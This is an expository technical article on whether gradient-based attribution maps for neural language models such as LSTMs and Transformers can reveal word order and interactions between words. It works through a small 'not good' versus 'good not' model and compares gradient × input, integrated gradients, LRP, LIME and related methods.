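# Whether gradient attributions in neural language models capture word order and structure

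## Sequence encoders, bag-of-words models and gradient attributions

Gradient attribution is a technique for explaining a neural network's output on one input. For text, it uses derivatives of the output with respect to the input to give each word a score that estimates how much the word affected the output. The scores for one input and one output form an attribution map, which software usually displays by shading the words. If a network has classified a film review as negative, a reader would expect dark shading on "dreadful" and little on "the".

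Word order can change what a text means. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. An attribution map gives each word one score and has no entry for the relation between two words. One objection to gradient attribution is that the map is a linear approximation of the network around a single input, so it can show only what a far simpler model, with no access to word order, would also show. Whether this objection holds depends on what the simpler model computes and what the scores measure.

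### Word embeddings and bags of words

A neural network works on numbers, so it first replaces each word with a vector, called its embedding, which it looks up in a table. The sentiment network studied in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) uses 60 numbers per word. Training usually adjusts the embeddings along with the rest of the network, and words with similar uses tend to end up with similar vectors. A word's embedding doesn't depend on its position, so "good" has the same vector at the start of a review as at the end.

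A bag-of-words model is a model whose output depends only on which words occur in a text and how often. In its linear form it stores one weight per word and adds up the weights:

$$s = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \theta(w_t)$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the words, $\theta(w)$ is the weight of word $w$, and $b$ is a constant. If "good" has weight 2, "not" has weight −0.5, and $b = 0$, then "not good" and "good not" both score 1.5. The two phrases would get equal scores with any other weights too, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

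The linear model has another weakness, unrelated to word order. "Not" changes the score by the same amount whether it appears with "good" or "bad". If "good" has a weight of 2, the weight of "not" must be below −2 to make "not good" negative, and "not bad" then scores worse than "bad". A nonlinear bag-of-words model can fix this, for example by summing the word embeddings and passing the result through further layers, which can learn that "not" and "bad" together are mild praise. It still gives "not good" and "good not" the same score, because the sum doesn't depend on word order.

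### How networks come to depend on order

A sequence encoder is a network that reads words in order and turns them into a vector. Much of the research on attribution and word order concerns one type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM goes through a sentence one word at a time and carries two vectors along: a cell state $c_t$, which serves as its memory, and a hidden state $h_t$, a filtered copy of the memory that feeds into the next step. At word $t$, with embedding $x_t$, it computes

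$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i), \quad f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)$$

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)$$

From these four vectors it calculates the new memory and the new hidden state:

$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new content $g_t$ enters the memory, the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. After the last word, a linear layer turns $h_T$ into one score per class. A bidirectional LSTM runs a second network over the sentence from back to front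 and joins the two final vectors.

Word order affects an LSTM's memory through the multiplications. Suppose the network writes 0.8 to one memory entry when it reads "good". If the forget gate for that entry is 0.9 at the next word, 0.72 remains, and if the gate is 0.1, only 0.08 remains. A word before "good" can't erase what hasn't been written yet, but it does affect $h_{t-1}$, which feeds into the gates and $g_t$ when the network reads "good". It can therefore shrink the value written for "good" or reverse its sign. An LSTM can thus give "not good" and "good not" different scores, though whether a trained one does so is an empirical question.

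Repeated substitution in the cell-state equation, starting from an empty memory, gives a form that Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, used to argue that the gates do most of the work:

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \Big( i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k \Big) \odot g_j$$

This resembles a bag-of-words model, which sums over words with a weight for each, but here the weight of word $j$ also depends on the other words and their positions. The weight shrinks as the sentence goes on, because each later forget gate multiplies it by a number below one, so recent words tend to have larger weights.

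Levy and colleagues removed parts of the LSTM to see which mattered. On the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection for next-word prediction, their medium-sized LSTM reached a perplexity of 83.9 (lower is better). When they replaced $g_t$ with a linear function of the current word, so that each word's content was fixed and context acted only through the gates, perplexity improved slightly to 80.5. Removing the gates raised it to 140.9. Gates can only scale a signal down, but they act on each entry separately, so they can still reverse a word's effect by closing the entries that count towards a positive score and leaving others open.

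Transformers, the architecture behind current large language models, relate the words of a text to one another through self-attention. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that without a positional signal, reordering the input only reorders the outputs. Designers therefore supply position separately, and the original design does this by adding a position embedding to each word embedding, as *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) examines an exception, causal attention, in which each word has access only to itself and the words before it. Causal attention depends on order even without position embeddings.

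### Scores from gradients

Let $f(x_1, \dots, x_T)$ be the output we are studying, such as the score of the class "negative". The gradient $\nabla_{x_t} f$ is a vector with one partial derivative for each number in the embedding $x_t$ of word $t$. Each derivative measures how fast the output changes when only that number changes. Training a network uses such derivatives, so software to compute them already exists. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the derivatives for every word.

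Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied gradient attribution to language after computer vision researchers had used it to highlight pixels. They approximated the class score by a first-order Taylor expansion, $f(x) \approx w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at the input, and took the absolute value of each derivative as the "saliency" of one embedding dimension. They tested this on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews with sentiment labels for every phrase. They drew each saliency map as a grid with a row per word and a column per dimension. In "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" stood out in a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, most sharply in the bidirectional LSTM.

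A reader usually wants one score per word, and there are several ways to get it. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector:

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_t} f \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{d} \Big( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,d}} \Big)^2}$$

It has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports the output from one that counts against it. Gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, and can be positive or negative:

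$$\nabla_{x_t} f \cdot x_t = \sum_d \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,d}} \, x_{t,d}$$

An attribution score depends on how the gradient is reduced to a single number. For an embedding of (2, 0.5) and a gradient of (0.5, −1), the gradient's norm is about 1.12, gradient × input is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the plain average of the derivatives, which some researchers have used, is −0.25. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) compared such variants in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* and concluded that the choice can greatly affect how well a method performs.

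A linear bag-of-words model gives a text the score $b + \sum_t u \cdot x_t$, where $x_t$ is the embedding of the word at position $t$ and the vector $u$ is the same at every position. The gradient with respect to each embedding is therefore $u$, so the gradient norm is the same for "dreadful" and "the". Gradient × input gives $u \cdot x_t$, which is the word's weight in the model. In an LSTM, the gradient at one word depends on all the others because their values set the gates, so the attribution for "good" may change when another word moves.

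Researchers still use gradient × input on recent models. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) applies it to Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models to estimate which of many items in a single prompt influence the answer, and treats the result as descriptive rather than causal evidence. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares a new method with it and other standard methods.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

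A derivative can mislead where the function has flattened out, or saturated. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$ because $x$ changed, but the function levels off at $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero.

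Saturation also occurs in language models. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually scaled the embeddings of the first ten words of 20 passages from zero to full strength and recorded the probability that an LSTM gave to the next word. The probability varied at intermediate strengths and levelled off near full strength. In one example, the network predicted "than" after "the shareholders claimed more" with a probability of 0.53. The gradient score for "more" was only −0.0009, although "more" is the obvious reason to expect "than".

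Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline $x'$ is a neutral input that stands for the absence of words. The score of word $t$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big) \, d\alpha$$

In the "than" example this gave "more" a score of 0.66. In practice a sum over steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found in 2017 that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact value, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was so nonlinear. For text they recommend a baseline of zero vectors, which doesn't correspond to any possible sentence. They argue that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. Bastings and colleagues also tried the embeddings of the unknown, mask and padding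 tokens as baselines, and the choice made a considerable difference for BERT, a widely used Transformer.

Integrated gradients satisfy a property known as completeness: the scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{IG}_t = f(x) - f(x')$$

The completeness of integrated gradients follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the "than" example, the four scores (−0.1814, −0.1363, 0.1890 and 0.6609) sum to 0.5322, close to the predicted probability of 0.5307. Gradient × input does not guarantee completeness. For example, the output of $f(a, b) = ab$ changes by 1 between a baseline of zero and $a = b = 1$. Integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each number, while gradient × input assigns 1 to each and so counts the change twice. However, completeness fixes only the total, which could be divided among the words in many different ways.

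### Occlusion, relevance propagation and LIME

Some attribution methods do without ordinary gradients and still produce one score per word. Occlusion replaces a word with the baseline and records the drop in output:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_t = 0)$$

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a version of occlusion on sentiment models. They measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over all test sentences that contained the word. They preferred this to gradient saliency, which in their view makes the overly strong assumption that the score is a linear combination of the inputs. Occlusion requires one extra run of the network per word, and it gives the network sentences with missing words, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

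Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the words. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it for image classifiers. The guiding principle is conservation: each layer should hand on the same total that it received. Consider a linear layer that computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, and let $R_j$ be the relevance that has arrived at unit $j$. The units below then receive

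$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by something close to zero. If two units contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with the value 2 and the relevance 2, they receive 3 and −1. An activation function such as tanh passes its relevance on unchanged. The relevances of the embedding dimensions, once added up, give the score of the word, and the word scores sum to the output apart from what the constants $b_j$ and the $\epsilon$ term absorb. Nothing in this procedure requires a model that uses word order. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, describe how it applies to bag-of-words classifiers too.

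LSTMs posed a problem for LRP, because its rule for linear layers does not cover two signals that multiply each other. Arras and colleagues proposed a rule for this in their 2017 paper on sentiment. Where a gate $z_g$ multiplies a source signal $z_s$ to give $z_j$, they set

$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_j$$

so that the source takes everything. They reason that the gate has already had its say in the forward pass, where it controlled how large the product was and hence how much relevance comes back to it. The rule has a consequence for word order. Gates are the means by which one word rescales another, and a word that acted purely through a gate would receive no relevance for having done so.

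Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared this rule with others that split the relevance between gate and source. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes a variant that gives half the relevance to each of two multiplied values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that one can compute that variant as gradient × input by altering the derivatives in the nonlinear layers.

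LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, treats the network as a black box. It masks random subsets of the words, records the outputs, and fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to them, where $z'$ has a 1 for each word that remains and a 0 for each that is gone. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2 / \sigma^2\big)$$

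where $z$ is a masked version of the text, $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly its influence fades with that distance. A cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues state openly that for text their explanation uses a bag of words. LIME thus answers a question about a sequence encoder with a linear bag-of-words model, fitted afresh to each sentence, although the network itself still receives the remaining words in their original order. They also concede that if the network is highly nonlinear even near the input, no faithful linear explanation may exist.

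On a linear bag-of-words model, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion, LRP and LIME all score each word by its weight, provided that the sentence has no repeated words, the baseline is zero vectors, the number of words is not capped and $\epsilon = 0$. Where their maps of an LSTM differ, the difference comes from something the LSTM does that the linear model does not, but this need not be the use of word order.

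### Order, interaction and structure

A model depends on order if rearranging the words of an input can change its output. An interaction between two or more words is their combined effect minus the sum of their separate effects. Hierarchical structure is the grouping of words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Because of this structure, "are" in "the keys to the cabinet are here" agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet".

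A model can be sensitive to word order without representing interactions between words, and vice versa. A model that added up word weights but counted the last word double would depend on order without interaction, while the nonlinear bag-of-words model that handles "not bad" has interaction without order. Bastings and colleagues built this distinction into their test data. In one set, an artificial marker word determines the correct label only if a certain other word also occurs somewhere in the text. In another, the order of two marker words determines the label. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2016 that importance scores cannot represent interactions, which later methods try to capture with second derivatives and scores for pairs of words. Their remark leaves open whether single-word scores can reflect order.

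Whether a model uses word order and whether its attribution map shows that use are therefore separate questions, and the map alone can't answer either. If the map for "not good" has a high positive score on "good" and almost nothing on "not", the network may have ignored the negation, or it may have used it in a way that the method misses. Arras and colleagues note in their 2019 comparison that an odd-looking map can come from a bad explanation method or from a classifier error. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017 because they could think of no empirical test that separated faults in the method from faults in the model or from the side effects of altering the inputs. Shuffling the words and looking at the output can test whether the model uses order, without any attribution. Testing whether the map shows that use is easier with a model whose use of order is known in advance.

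An attribution map that looks sensible is weak evidence that it captures word order or structure, since a linear bag-of-words model also gives large weights to "dreadful" and "excellent". Some evaluations have even given attributions better scores for resembling such a model. Murdoch and colleagues developed contextual decomposition, which splits an LSTM's output into the part due to a chosen phrase and the rest, and they measured how well its word scores correlated with the weights of a linear bag-of-words model. Arras and colleagues objected that such a model ignores the word order and context that an LSTM can take into account.

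Researchers want attribution maps to be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computed rather than what looks sensible to a person. Most definitions of faithfulness are informal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter one, which requires the scores to predict, within a set tolerance, the effects of a specified family of interventions, such as masking a word. It holds that gradient methods fail this test because sensitivity to tiny changes need not match the effect of larger ones. The choice of interventions also matters for word order, since a map could perfectly predict the effect of masking any single word but not the effect of swapping two words.

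## The argument that an attribution map is only a linear approximation

The objection that an attribution map is only a linear approximation has four steps:

1. The gradient at an input contains the coefficients of the network's first-order Taylor expansion, the best linear approximation to the network close to that input.
2. The expansion is a sum with one term per word, like a linear bag-of-words model.
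3. Such a sum cannot express an interaction, for example "not" reversing the effect of "good".
4. A map built from these coefficients therefore cannot reveal interactions or the use of word order, even if the network depends on both.

The claim about interactions is correct, but the expansion is not quite a bag-of-words model. The conclusion holds for a single map but not for several maps of related sentences.

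### The expansion as a sum over words

Let $x$ be the embeddings of a sentence and $z$ any other input of the same length. The first-order Taylor expansion around $x$ is

$$f(z) \approx f(x) + \sum_{t} \nabla_{x_t} f(x) \cdot (z_t - x_t)$$

If $z$ is $x$ with the embedding of word $t$ set to zero, the expansion predicts that the output will drop by $\nabla_{x_t} f(x) \cdot x_t$, which is gradient × input. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) describes the method in these terms, as a way to simulate removing a word without running the network again. The link between gradients and a linear approximation follows from calculus, and nobody disputes it.

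Collecting the constants gives

$$f(z) \approx b + \sum_{t} u_t \cdot z_t, \qquad u_t = \nabla_{x_t} f(x), \qquad b = f(x) - \sum_t u_t \cdot x_t$$

A linear bag-of-words model has almost the same form as the expansion, but it uses the same vector $u$ at every position. The expansion has a separate vector $u_t$ for each position, so "good" could count as +1 in the first position and −1 in the second. Subtraction depends on order in the same way, because $a - b$ gives the first number a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1, even though the two numbers don't interact. The expansion is therefore an additive model with one weight per word and position, and it can depend on word order.

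In the expansion, one word can't change the effect of another. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a given position changes the sum by the same amount whatever the other words are. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the weather. If the effect of wind speed depends on the temperature, both variables still get scores, but you can't detect the interaction from the scores alone.

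Researchers commonly score a phrase by adding up the scores of its words, which also assumes that the words' contributions are additive. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) does this when it compares its own method with gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LIME, because those four score only single words.

The argument is weaker when it moves from the expansion to the map. The expansion has no interaction terms, but its coefficients are derivatives of the full network, so they can depend on the surrounding words and their order. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how much of that dependence is visible in the map.

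### "Not good" and "good not"

Suppose that a sentence has two positions and each embedding has two numbers, a sentiment value $g$ and a negation value $m$. "Good" is (1, 0), "not" is (0, 1) and an empty position is (0, 0). The output is

$$f = g_1 + g_2\,(1 - 2m_1)$$

A sentiment word contributes its own score in either position, but a negation in the first position reverses the score of a sentiment word in the second. "Not good" scores −1 and "good not" scores +1. "Good" alone scores +1 in either position, and "not" alone scores 0. The factor $1 - 2m_1$ acts much like an LSTM gate, except that it can become negative.

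The four derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial g_1} = 1, \quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_1} = -2g_2, \quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial g_2} = 1 - 2m_1, \quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_2} = 0$$

For "not good", the partial derivatives are 1, −2, −1 and 0. Gradient × input gives "not" a score of $0 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-2) = -2$ and "good" a score of $1 \cdot (-1) + 0 \cdot 0 = -1$. The scores sum to −3, but the output is only 1 lower than for the empty input, so completeness fails.

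Integrated gradients with a zero-vector baseline scales both embeddings by a factor $\alpha$ that runs from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to $m_1$ is $-2\alpha$, which averages −1. The derivative with respect to $g_2$ is $1 - 2\alpha$, which falls from +1 to −1 and averages 0. "Not" therefore gets −1 and "good" gets 0, and these scores sum to −1, as completeness requires.

For "good not" the derivatives are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Both methods give "good" +1 and "not" 0.

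| | "not good" | "good not" |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | −1 | +1 |
| Gradient × input | not −2, good −1 | good +1, not 0 |
| Integrated gradients | not −1, good 0 | good +1, not 0 |
| Linear expansion around "not good" | −1 | +3 |

The last row comes from the expansion around "not good", $f \approx 2 + g_1 - 2m_1 - g_2$. It is exact for the sentence itself, and also for "not" alone (0) and "good" alone (+1) if each stays in its original position. Its errors appear when both words change. It predicts 2 instead of 0 for the empty input and 3 instead of 1 for "good not". Occlusion gives the same scores as gradient × input here because the model is linear in each word when the other is fixed.

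Gradient × input and integrated gradients differ on "not good" because they handle the interaction between the two words differently. The phrase scores −1, while the separate effects of "not" and "good" add up to +1, so the interaction is −2. Gradient × input assigns the full −2 to each word, counting it twice, while integrated gradients assigns half to each.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved a general version of this relation. They consider methods that are complete for a fixed baseline, give no score to a feature that never affects the output, and are linear in the model, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. Integrated gradients meets these conditions. For a smooth model, the scores of any such method equal gradient × input, measured from the baseline, plus the method's attributions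 for the remainder of the Taylor expansion. In the example the remainder is

$$-2\,(m_1 - 1)(g_2 - 1)$$

It rises by 2, from −2 for the empty input to 0 for "not good". Integrated gradients credits 1 to each word, which turns −2 and −1 into −1 and 0. Under a further continuity condition, Taimeskhanov and Garreau also bound the size of this correction by the model's curvature, meaning the size of its second derivatives. The choice among such methods matters less when a model is closer to linear.

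### One map compared with several

Gradient × input gives "good" a score of −1 in "not good" and +1 in "good not". A linear bag-of-words model would give the word the same score in both sentences, so no single model of that kind can fit both maps. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong if it covers more than one map.

The argument is almost right for a single map, because a word list that gives each word a fixed weight can reproduce any one map of a sentence without repeated words. For example, someone who sees only the integrated-gradients map of "not good", with −1 for "not" and 0 for "good", cannot distinguish the model from a word list with those weights. That list would describe the model poorly, because in the model "not" has no sentiment of its own and "good" alone scores +1. The gradient × input map has the same problem, with weights of −2 for "not" and −1 for "good".

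Repeated words are an exception. If word order has no effect on a model's output, two copies of a word must have the same gradient, because exchanging them changes nothing. A single map that gives different scores to two occurrences of "good" therefore rules out any bag-of-words model, linear or not. However, an LSTM can produce this difference without using any grammar if its memory of early words fades.

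Real maps can also look like lists of words scored separately. Wallace and colleagues examined a bidirectional LSTM's map of a review that called an actor "talented and terribly charismatic". Gradient × input gave "terribly" a negative score, although the word strengthens the praise. To see whether this was typical, they took positive examples containing "great" and replaced it with "terribly awesome", "terribly wonderful" or "terribly impressive". They ranked the words in each of the 66 resulting examples by score, with 1 as the most negative. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1.

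The linear approximation probably does not explain the map's treatment of "terribly". When Wallace and colleagues removed each word and recorded the change in the network's confidence, which involves no linear approximation, the average rank of "terribly" was still 1.68. The network generally became more confident in a positive prediction without the word. Wallace and colleagues attribute the problem to the confidence values, which they consider an unreliable measure of a network's uncertainty. When they used a measure based on similar training examples instead, the average rank was 7.9. The map may therefore have represented the network's confidence fairly, but that confidence may have been a poor guide to the word's role.

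Comparing maps can establish more, depending on how the sentences differ. If a model's output does not depend on word order, rearranging the words rearranges their gradients in the same way, and every word keeps its score. This is true even of nonlinear bag-of-words models. So if a word's score changes when the same words are reordered, the model cannot be a bag-of-words model, linear or nonlinear.

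Such a change shows that the model depends on word order, but not that the words interact. In the earlier model that counts the last word double, if "good" and "fine" both have a weight of 1, then "good fine" and "fine good" both score 3, but each word gets an attribution of 2 when it comes last and 1 when it comes first. The maps therefore show that the model uses order even though the two scores are equal.

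An interaction can be detected by keeping a word in place and replacing its neighbour. In the worked example, suppose that "quite" has the embedding (0, 0). Gradient × input then gives "good" a score of +1 in "quite good" and −1 in "not good". An additive model with one weight per word and position would give "good" the same score in both. A nonlinear bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, could also produce this difference because it can learn interactions. Evidence for both order and interaction therefore requires both kinds of comparison, and even then it may not be evidence for phrases or grammar.

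Maps can also support the opposite finding. *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (2016) combined a sentiment classifier's gradients over many texts into one estimate per word. The classifier used bag-of-words inputs but could have learned a nonlinear function. The combined gradients ranked "excellent" and "great" as the most positive words and "worst" and "waste" as the most negative, and they closely matched the classifier's decision boundary. The paper concluded that the classifier had learned a linear function. A single gradient could not have supported this conclusion, because every smooth function is approximately linear near any one point.

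The outputs alone are often enough to tell whether a model uses word order. The example model must use order, since it scores "not good" at −1 and "good not" at +1. The maps also show which words changed their effect.

### Methods that look further than one point

Defenders of integrated gradients can reply that the argument doesn't apply to this method, because it averages gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. They are right that the method isn't local to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it to use gradients at weaker versions of the input because saturation can make the gradient at the input itself tiny.

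The result is still one number per word, however, and by completeness these numbers add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. In the "not good" example, averaging also hides a reversal. The derivative for "good" starts at +1, when the negation is weak, and ends at −1, when the negation is at full strength, so "good" gets an average score of 0, the same as a word with no effect. A plot of the derivative along the path would show the reversal but not its cause.

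Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, place local and less local methods in one framework. They proved that eight methods, including gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME, all fit a simple model $g$ to the network $f$ in some neighbourhood of the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

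The random variable $\xi$ determines how the input varies, and the loss $\ell$ measures the disagreement between the two models. In all eight cases $g$ is linear. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in whether the loss compares the models' outputs or their gradients. Plain gradients use the input plus random noise that shrinks towards zero. Integrated gradients uses copies of the input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1, and gradient × input uses a scaling factor that approaches 1. LIME and occlusion use inputs with some features removed.

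Scaling and masking leave every word in its position, so the linear model is never fitted to a reordered sentence, and a map can be accurate in these neighbourhoods without capturing word order. Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any model of the same simple type could achieve. For example, the expansion around "not good" has no error when one word is removed but an error of 2 when the words are swapped.

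They illustrated the theorem with a neural network trained on World Health Organization data to predict life expectancy from 20 features. When they set the features that a method ranked as unimportant to zero, integrated gradients, gradient × input, LIME and occlusion did best. When they added random noise to those features instead, plain and smoothed gradients did best. Which method appeared most faithful thus depended largely on the test. Neither test reordered the inputs, which a test of word order would need to do.

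*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) repeats this view of attribution and suggests that Shapley values overcome occlusion's failure to capture joint effects. A word's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the words could be added to an empty input, each in its own position. The effect of "not" is 0 if it is added first and −2 if "good" is already there, so its average is −1. The effect of "good" is +1 if it is added first and −1 if "not" is already there, so its average is 0. Integrated gradients gives the same scores. Both scores reflect the joint effect, but a reader cannot recover it from them.

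### An exact linear map

The word "approximation" suggests that a more exact linear map would serve better. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, tested how exact such a map can be. For a given text, a language model turns the token embeddings $x_0, \dots, x_k$ into an output embedding $y$, from which it derives the next token. The ordinary matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, does not reproduce $y$ when multiplied by the input, because the model is nonlinear. Golden therefore changed the calculation of the derivatives. The attention weights, the scaling factors in the normalisation layers and the nonlinear part of the activation functions keep the values they had for this text and count as constants. What remains is linear in the embeddings:

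$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J_i^{+}(x) \, x_i$$

For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", this sum reproduced the outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one in a million at standard numerical precision. The models' weights and predictions did not change.

A language model's output for one text is thus almost exactly a sum over tokens, as in a linear model. Each matrix $J_i^+(x)$ multiplies only its own token's embedding but depends on the whole sequence. The model is therefore not a bag of words, since word order and interactions between tokens affect the matrices. Golden had to compute new matrices for every text and notes that they would be extremely different even for an input a short distance away in embedding space.

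The same treatment of "not good" holds the factor $1 - 2m_1$ constant at −1. The output becomes $g_1 - g_2$, so "good" gets −1 and "not" gets 0. LRP gives the same scores if it uses the rule that assigns no relevance to gates. The phrase now has three maps, with scores for ("not", "good") of (−2, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The last two both sum exactly to the output but attribute its negative value to different words. An exact sum at one input therefore does not determine how to divide an interaction between words.

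All three approaches agree on "good not", where the negation has nothing to reverse. Disagreement between methods can therefore be a sign of nonlinearity in a model, though either a saturated unit or an interaction between words can cause the disagreement.

### Reordering and position

Another reply is that the test was unfair. The Taylor expansion is meant for small changes, and swapping two words is a large change because it replaces both embeddings at once. On this view, the error of 2 for "good not" shows only that the test applied the expansion to too large a change.

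This argument is mathematically sound, but accepting it means accepting the main criticism of attribution maps, because a linear approximation is reliable only for small changes and text has none. A word is either "good" or some other word, and two words are either in one order or in the other. Golden similarly observes that language models only receive embeddings of actual tokens, never the points in between. Han and colleagues conclude that none of their eight methods suits discrete inputs in general, and recommend designing new methods around discrete changes. Reorderings could be such changes, but the resulting explanation would no longer be a gradient.

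Transformers offer a way to bring position into the map itself. In designs that add a position embedding $P_i$ to the word embedding $E_i$, position is part of the input, and an attribution method can give it a score. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, do this for LRP. The relevance $R(z_i)$ that arrives at the combined embedding $z_i = E_i + P_i$ is split in proportion, so that position receives

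$$R(P_i) = P_i \, \frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}$$

for each entry of the vectors. If the word contributes 2 to an entry and the position contributes 1, an incoming relevance of 3 divides into 2 and 1. Earlier versions of LRP for Transformers ignored the position's share. Bakish and colleagues proved that this violates LRP's conservation principle.

Many current models, including those of the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, use rotary encodings instead. These rotate the vectors that the model compares in every attention layer, by an angle that depends on position, and add nothing to the input. Bakish and colleagues therefore treat each token as a pair: its word embedding and a separate positional input for every layer. They add up the positive relevance of the word and all its positional inputs, so the final map again has one score per token. In their tests on language and vision models,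 their method outperformed the best earlier version of LRP, and in some cases the positional relevance alone did too.

A positional score looks like something that a bag-of-words model could not have, but it isn't proof that a model uses word order. Consider a linear model that applies the same weights $u$ at every position to the combined embeddings:

$$f = \sum_{i} u \cdot (E_i + P_i)$$

Rearranging the words doesn't change this sum, because it contains the same words and the same position embeddings. Yet the position embeddings get scores of $u \cdot P_i$, which are generally not zero. Positional scores can also miss some of the model's use of word order, since causal attention depends on order even without position embeddings.

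This option is not available for recurrent networks. An LSTM has no position input to differentiate with respect to, because order enters through the sequence in which it reads the words. The only way to represent a swap in its inputs is to exchange the two word embeddings, as in the calculation that predicted +3 for "good not".

### Formal limits on what attributions reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) addresses the more general question of what a person can infer about a model from its attributions. It covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. "Linear" here means only that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

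They imagine someone who wants to know which of two ways a model behaves when one feature changes near the input, for example whether the output rises or falls. The person has only the attributions and must decide between the two. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. For any rule of decision, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

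$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Random guessing achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on these attributions is guaranteed to do better. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any score, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both. Such a model is nonlinear somewhere between the input and the baseline. A complete method has to account for that nonlinearity, even though it is irrelevant to the person's question.

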